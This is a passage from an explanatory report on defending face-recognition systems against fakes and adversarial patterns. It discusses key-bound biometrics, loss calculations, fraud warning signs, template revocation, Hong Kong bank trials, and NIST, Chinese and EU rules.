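The *FACESEC* and *StyleAT* experiments showed that matchers trained to resist attacks don't reliably keep their robustness scores when the attack or the attacker's knowledge changes. A score applies only to the attack and level of attacker knowledge tested, so a vendor who quotes one should specify both.

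An operator can check part of this before paying for an installation. Staff can use the reader for a week in its final position and at its normal threshold, while a tester presents printed and on-screen images of consenting employees at different times of day. This will show whether the vendor's error rates hold for the simplest attacks on this camera, but not how the reader handles expensive ones.

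### Why so few recorded crimes involve adversarial patterns

Reports of the Dutch, Hong Kong and Spanish frauds mention blended portraits, altered documents and face swaps, but no patterns computed to mislead a matcher. RealAI opened its bank account as a test. Ten years after Sharif and colleagues presented their glasses, documented crimes using such patterns are scarce.

Criminals may have easier methods than adversarial attacks, and they have no reason to prefer the attacks that researchers study most. A printed photograph unlocks many phones, and Wang, Luo and Lau found that many of the software kits behind apps' face checks were insecure. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) notes that earlier researchers had concentrated on whether the models resist adversarial attacks and had paid little attention to the procedure around them.

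Computed patterns are also conspicuous and unreliable. Wang, Liu and colleagues write in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* that earlier physical attacks often rely on visibly suspicious patterns and are sensitive to their surroundings. Respondents to the industry survey by Cao and colleagues also considered cheap attacks the greater threat, but the survey covered only 40 people and recorded their opinions, not actual crimes.

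These attacks may instead be happening without anyone noticing. A successful impersonation appears in the log as an ordinary acceptance. The bank may later learn that the customer didn't make the payment, but blame a stolen phone or passcode. The Dutch and Spanish frauds were discovered only because the attackers made mistakes, and an attacker whose glasses fool the system may not make any.

How much can be inferred from an absence of recorded attacks depends on how likely an attack is to be recognised. If each attack has a probability d of being recognised, the chance that N attacks all go unrecognised is (1 − d)^N. An empty record is hard to reconcile with more than about four attacks if d is 50%, or more than about 300 if d is 1%.

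For payments and bank accounts, the first explanation seems more likely. Victims complain when money disappears, and anyone who looked at a stored picture of the attempt would see any pattern the attacker wore. For watchlists, the absence of recorded cases is almost worthless as evidence, because nobody loses money when a banned gambler walks past a camera and the system has no reason to keep his picture.

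A bank could estimate d, the share of attacks its fraud team recognises, by hiring testers to make a known number of attacks without telling the team. If the team recognised two out of 20, d would be about 10%, and up to 28 real attacks could still have happened without any appearing in the bank's records.

A bank could also take a random sample of confirmed frauds in which the face check accepted the picture, and have two reviewers independently record what each picture shows. The reviewers could tell a pattern worn by the attacker from a photograph or the customer's own face. They would miss faint changes to an injected picture, so the bank should also run the sample through a second recognition network. Many patterns fool only the network the attacker computed them on, so the bank should look more closely at any picture that scores high on one network and low on the other. This method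 can't cover phones that match faces locally, because they don't send the bank any pictures.

If attackers don't use computed patterns because photographs and injected video are easier, the patterns should start to appear once a bank blocks those methods. If attackers already use the patterns unnoticed, they should be in the bank's older pictures. The bank could help distinguish the two explanations by comparing samples from before and after the change, provided it had kept enough pictures and the law allowed it to use them.

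A watchlist operator needs an independent record of who was present. A casino could use staff sightings or loyalty card records to find listed people whom the camera missed, then check the footage for unusual glasses, make-up or patches. It should also check the footage of an equal number of listed people whom the camera recognised, because some visitors wear unusual glasses for ordinary reasons.

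## Combining biometrics with other checks and responding to attacks

A fake that succeeds 7% of the time is a serious problem if face recognition is an account's only protection, but much less of one if the attacker must also steal the victim's phone. Without waiting for a better detector, an operator can add a second check, limit how much an attacker can gain from one success, and respond to attacks faster.

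### Using a face to release a key

In the strongest common design, the customer's face data never reaches the server. When a customer registers, the phone creates two linked numbers, called keys. The private key stays in the phone's secure hardware, which signs the server's login requests only if the face matches. The server gets only the public key, which it uses to check the signatures. An attacker with a perfect mask but no phone can't produce the signature. Stealing the server's database doesn't help either, because public keys can't be used to sign requests.

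Passkeys, which replace passwords on many websites, work this way. The phone also ties each passkey to the website that registered it, so a fake bank site can't obtain a signature that the real bank would accept. Text-message codes lack this protection. As NIST points out, a customer can type one into a fake site, and the fraudster can pass it on to the real one. In *New Anti-Digital Fraud Measures* (2025), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, tells banks to use a registered device by default, instead of text messages, to confirm logins and high-risk transactions.

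A phone wallet uses the same idea at a till. The phone holds a key for the customer's card. After a face or fingerprint check, it produces a code that is valid for one payment. The shop needs no camera and stores no templates.

Two details can weaken the design. Many passkeys sync to the customer's other devices through an online account, so an attacker who takes over that account may not need to steal a phone. NIST allows copyable keys at its middle level of security but not at its highest. Some devices can sign a login without checking a face or PIN, and they report this in the signed reply. NIST requires the server to count such a login as proof of possession alone, so a bank that ignores the report may accept a thief who never passed a face check.

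### What each Android class may unlock

Android's *Biometrics* shows that the three security classes, which depend partly on the test limits for fakes, differ in what a match can do.

| Check | Unlock the phone | Confirm the user to an app | Release a stored key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 biometric | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class 2 biometric | Yes | Yes | No |
| Class 1 biometric | Yes | No | No |
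| PIN, pattern or password | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With a Class 2 face check, the app receives only the phone's report of a match, which an attacker who controls the phone's software may be able to forge. With Class 3, the app can require a signature that the hardware produces only after a match. A bank should therefore insist on Class 3 and have its server check the signature.

Android offers two kinds of key. A time-based key stays usable for a set period after a successful check, so someone who snatches an unlocked phone may be able to use the key. An operation-based key requires a new check for each use, so it suits payments better. NIST similarly requires the check that releases a key to be separate from the one that unlocks the phone, though it lets agencies relax this for phones they manage.

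As the last row of the table shows, a thief who has watched the owner type the PIN may not need a fake face. An app can reduce this risk by creating a key that only a biometric can release, but it then needs another way to help customers whose faces the phone stops recognising.

### When the face carries the whole decision

At a face-payment till or a door that doesn't require a card, an attacker has to defeat only the face check. For online government services, NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device, because faces aren't secret and a false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation. NIST's rules don't bind shops or office landlords, but the same reasons apply to them.

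Requiring a card or phone as well as a biometric also gives the operator something to cancel. An office can block a lost card within minutes and issue another, but if someone makes a mask of an employee who enters by face alone, the office can only remove that employee from the face system. The mask also works at every door and till that recognises the employee, who would notice a stolen phone or card but may not know about the mask.

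### Comparing expected losses

Suppose a chain of unstaffed shops takes a million face payments a year. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Attackers make 2,000 attempts a year with fakes of particular customers, and the system accepts 7%. After each success, an attacker spends €300 before the customer notices. The expected annual fraud loss is:

loss = attempts × share accepted × amount taken = 2,000 × 0.07 × €300 = €42,000

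In the second design, the customer must also tap a registered phone. If attackers have the victim's phone in 2% of attempts, only 40 attempts can succeed, and the loss falls to 40 × 0.07 × €300, or €840.

In the third design, a customer can spend €30 a day with a face alone and needs a PIN for anything more. If the attacker knows the PIN 5% of the time, a successful attack takes an average of 0.95 × €30 + 0.05 × €300, or €43.50. With 140 successful attacks a year, the loss is €6,090.

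Extra checks also lose sales. Suppose 2% of all sales fail because the customer has no working phone, and each would have earned €1 of profit. Suppose also that 5% of sales need a PIN, that 2% of those customers give up, and that each sale lost this way would have earned €5.

| Design | Fraud | Lost sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face alone | €42,000 | €0 | €42,000 |
| Face and phone | €840 | €20,000 | €20,840 |
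| Face, with a PIN above €30 a day | €6,090 | €5,000 | €11,090 |

The phone stops far more fraud, but the PIN costs less overall. If the shops also took bank cards and this saved 90% of the lost sales, the total cost would be €2,840 with the phone and €6,590 with the PIN, making the phone the better choice.

Doubling the number of attempts or the share of fakes accepted doubles the fraud in every row, so neither changes which design has the lowest fraud loss. That depends mainly on how often the attacker has the phone. The fraud loss with a phone is €42,000 multiplied by the share of attempts in which the attacker has it, so it equals the PIN design's €6,090 when that share is 14.5%.

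The shops can't safely estimate the share from their current fraud, because once they require a phone, attackers without one will leave and phone thieves will remain. If phone thieves make 300 attempts a year, the loss is 300 × 0.07 × €300, or €6,300, slightly more than with the PIN.

### How shared weaknesses undo the gain

The calculation for the phone assumes that a fake is no more likely to pass when the attacker has the victim's phone. This may be wrong for relatives and flatmates, who can borrow the phone, take good photographs and perhaps resemble the owner. If all 40 attempts come from such people and half succeed, the loss rises from €840 to €6,000.

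Recovery procedures can do more damage. Suppose a customer who has forgotten the PIN can reset it by passing a face check in the app. If the app is as easy to fool as the till, anyone who can fool the till can soon reset the PIN too, and the loss returns to €42,000. The same happens if a face check is enough to register a new phone.

HKMA treats a customer's request to change the default login method as a high-risk transaction and bars banks from approving it by text message. It accepts other methods, including a registered device, a call back, a branch visit and biometrics. A bank that used biometrics alone would recreate the shared weakness, so it should combine them with one of the others.

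Small details of a limit also matter. If the €30 limit applied to each payment rather than each day, an attacker could make ten payments and take the full €300. If the phone only had to be nearby instead of tapped on the till, an attacker could meet that requirement by standing behind the victim in the queue.

### Signals of an attack

Failed attempts are the simplest sign of an attack, especially several against one account, or a few against many accounts from one terminal or device. A sudden run of scores just below the threshold also deserves attention. At tills and doors, the operator should log the terminal, time, score and model version, because investigators will need them after an attack.

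Online services can collect more. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network issued an alert on deepfake fraud, FinCEN (2024), with a list of warning signs. According to Arnold & Porter's *Dangers of artificial intelligence deepfakes* (2024), they include:

- a customer who uses a third-party webcam plugin, or tries to switch to another means of communication, during a live check
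- location or device data that doesn't fit the identity documents
- an identity photograph that also appears in an online gallery of AI-generated faces
- a new account with a pattern of rapid transactions

For existing accounts, the warning signs in Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Asks* also include logins from an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile and coordinated activity across several similar accounts.

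A single suspicious signal is little proof of an attack. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and a webcam plugin appears in half of attacks and 1% of honest sessions. A session with the plugin has only a 0.5% chance of being an attack. If a location mismatch appears at the same rates, and independently of the plugin in both groups, a session with both signals has a 20% chance of being an attack, which is high enough to justify a call to the customer. But an honest customer working abroad on a company laptop may well show both signals, so a bank should measure how often they occur together before it relies on the 20% figure.

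HKMA's *Good Practices for Countering Deepfake Attacks* (2025) recommends similar monitoring, along with software that looks for similar faces and compares the backgrounds of selfies. Background checks might have helped in the Dutch account-opening case, where the altered selfies showed places the fraudster had stayed.

### What reviewers can and can't do

Many banks send suspicious selfies to an employee for review. The HKMA wants banks to train these reviewers to recognise deepfakes, while Haider considers it unfair and unreliable to ask staff to spot them by eye. Haider gives no error rates, but the objection is sensible because a deepfake that has already fooled the software may have no visible flaw.

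Haider's alternative is a short script. The reviewer checks whether the vendor's software flagged the device or camera and whether the applicant's details are consistent, then decides whether to require a second step. The second step could be a new selfie on another device, a call to a number the bank has confirmed independently, or a visit to a branch. These steps give the reviewer new evidence, whereas looking longer at the same picture usually doesn't.

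Reviewers are more useful for catching obvious errors that software misses, such as a woman's passport submitted with a man's selfie. But they see very few real attacks, so they can easily slip into approving everything. A bank can mix known fakes into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

### Lockout, lost phones and leaked templates

Beyond the 30-second delays, NIST requires a system to disable the biometric after 50 failed attempts in a row, or 100 if it has presentation attack detection (PAD), and to offer another method if the customer has one set up. These upper limits are far too high against a good fake. If a fake succeeds in 7% of attempts, an attacker has a 52% chance of success within ten independent tries and a 97% chance within 50. A service that protects money should disable the biometric much sooner.

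With a key-bound biometric, a lost phone is easy to deal with. The customer reports the loss, the bank deletes the public key, and the phone can no longer log in. The customer's face is unaffected and can release a new key on a new phone. Under Android's guidelines, manufacturers should also encrypt stored templates with a key unique to the device and sign them so that a copied template won't work on another phone.

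A leak from a central database is harder to repair. Some systems limit the damage by storing a scrambled template that they can replace. In a simplified version, a secret pattern determines which numbers in the template change sign. If only the first number changes sign, the template (2, 1, 2) from the earlier example becomes (−2, 1, 2). The system makes the same change to the numbers from each new picture, so (2, 2, 1) becomes (−2, 2, 1), and the two still score 0.89.

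After a leak, the operator changes the pattern to flip only the second number, and stores (2, −1, 2). The stolen template now scores (−4 − 1 + 4)/9, or −0.11, and the system rejects it. Real schemes must be much harder to reverse than this example. They fail if the attacker steals the pattern along with the template, and none helps against someone who already has a photograph of the victim.

The operator should therefore first establish whether pictures, templates, secret patterns or all three leaked. If pictures leaked, or templates from which an attacker could reconstruct faces, re-enrolment alone isn't enough, and affected customers need a second check from then on. Re-enrolment also needs protection, because an attacker can use the confusion to enrol his own face. A bank can require the customer's registered phone for re-enrolment, and an office can re-enrol people in person.

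### Updating the model and testing again

A new recognition model usually produces templates that can't be compared with the old ones, so the operator must either recompute everyone's templates from pictures it has kept or enrol everyone again. The new model also needs a new threshold and new measurements of false acceptance, false rejection and resistance to fakes, because the old results came from a different model.

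An operator can reduce the risk by running the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, without acting on the new model's results, and examining the attempts on which the two disagree. The operator should also keep every fake that has succeeded in a test or a real attack and try them all again after each update, because a fix for one attack can make the system vulnerable to another that had already been fixed.

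During an attack, operators need a faster first response than retraining. A shop can require a PIN for every payment, an office can require cards as well as faces, and a bank can hold transfers from accounts with suspicious logins. The operator should also save the pictures, scores and device data before routine deletion removes them. Haider advises asking vendors in advance how long they keep such evidence.

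### Hong Kong's 2026 trials

Hong Kong has organised one of the few programmes in which banks test these defences with their regulator. HKMA (2025) announced a second round of its Generative AI Sandbox, with trials starting in early 2026. Twenty banks and 14 technology partners tested 27 uses of AI, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*, though many were unrelated to biometrics. On 15 October 2026, HKMA published a report on the lessons learned, according to HK01's *金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢*.

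Ping An Digital Bank (2026) reported that its system for detecting forged faces in selfies was over 96% accurate in a trial. The bank didn't give the number of pictures or report missed fakes separately from rejected genuine pictures. If 90% of the test pictures were genuine, a detector that accepted all of them and missed 40% of the fakes would also score 96%. Before the trial, Fintech News Hong Kong had reported a 99% success rate against deepfakes for the system of OneConnect, the bank's technology partner. Without knowing how either figure was measured, a buyer can't tell whether the trial contradicted the earlier claim.

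HSBC also tested fraud defences in the sandbox, according to *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026). Fintech News Hong Kong reports that a digital bank used the sandbox to develop a face watch list in response to a rise in mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. The list could help link applications made by the same fraudster, but it gives fraudsters a reason to dodge recognition, so the bank needs to test dodging as well as impersonation.

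In *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025), the HKMA wrote that banks using the recommended tools and practices had improved their detection of sophisticated live deepfakes "by more than 95% in number", a claim sometimes quoted as proof that such defences work. This seems to mean that the banks caught nearly twice as many, which could be because the detectors improved or because attacks became more common. Telling which would require the number of missed attacks.

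### What the rules require now

NIST's current guidelines, SP 800-63-4, date from 2025 and apply to US government online services. NIST requires PAD for faces but only recommends it for fingerprints and irises. It also recommends, but doesn't generally require, that the server check the integrity of the sensor and device, for example through attestation. The matching threshold must be fixed, so an agency can't reduce a high false match rate in one demographic group by setting a stricter threshold for that group alone. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has published criteria for the new version that cover its provisions on injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

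China's rules concentrate on consent and data protection. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025, an operator may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would serve the same purpose. The operator must also offer a convenient alternative to anyone who refuses face recognition. These requirements don't oblige it to add a second check to face recognition. A till that accepts either a face or a phone complies more easily than one that accepts only a face, but an attacker can choose whichever is weaker.

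The Chinese measures also require operators to keep face data inside the recognition device and off the internet, unless the law provides otherwise or the person gives separate consent. This makes a single large leak less likely but leaves templates in many readers, and those readers need protection from flaws like the ones Kaspersky found in a door terminal. Operators must encrypt the data, control access and detect intrusions. They must assess the risks before they start and again after a major security incident. They must also register with the authorities within 30 business days of reaching 100,000 stored faces. The measures set no limit on how many fakes a system may accept.

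Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, with measures where appropriate against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples), and attacks on confidentiality. But the Act's list of high-risk systems excludes biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Systems that unlock a phone, check a banking customer's selfie, or match a face to a card at a door therefore normally fall outside Article 15.

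A watchlist camera is more likely to be covered, because the list includes remote biometric identification. The position is less clear for a till or door that compares each person with everyone enrolled, but it probably isn't covered either. The Act defines remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, and a customer who looks into a terminal to pay is actively involved. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list. Operators should check the amended text for the current date. Anyone buying an exempt system will have to write resistance to adversarial attacks into the contract.
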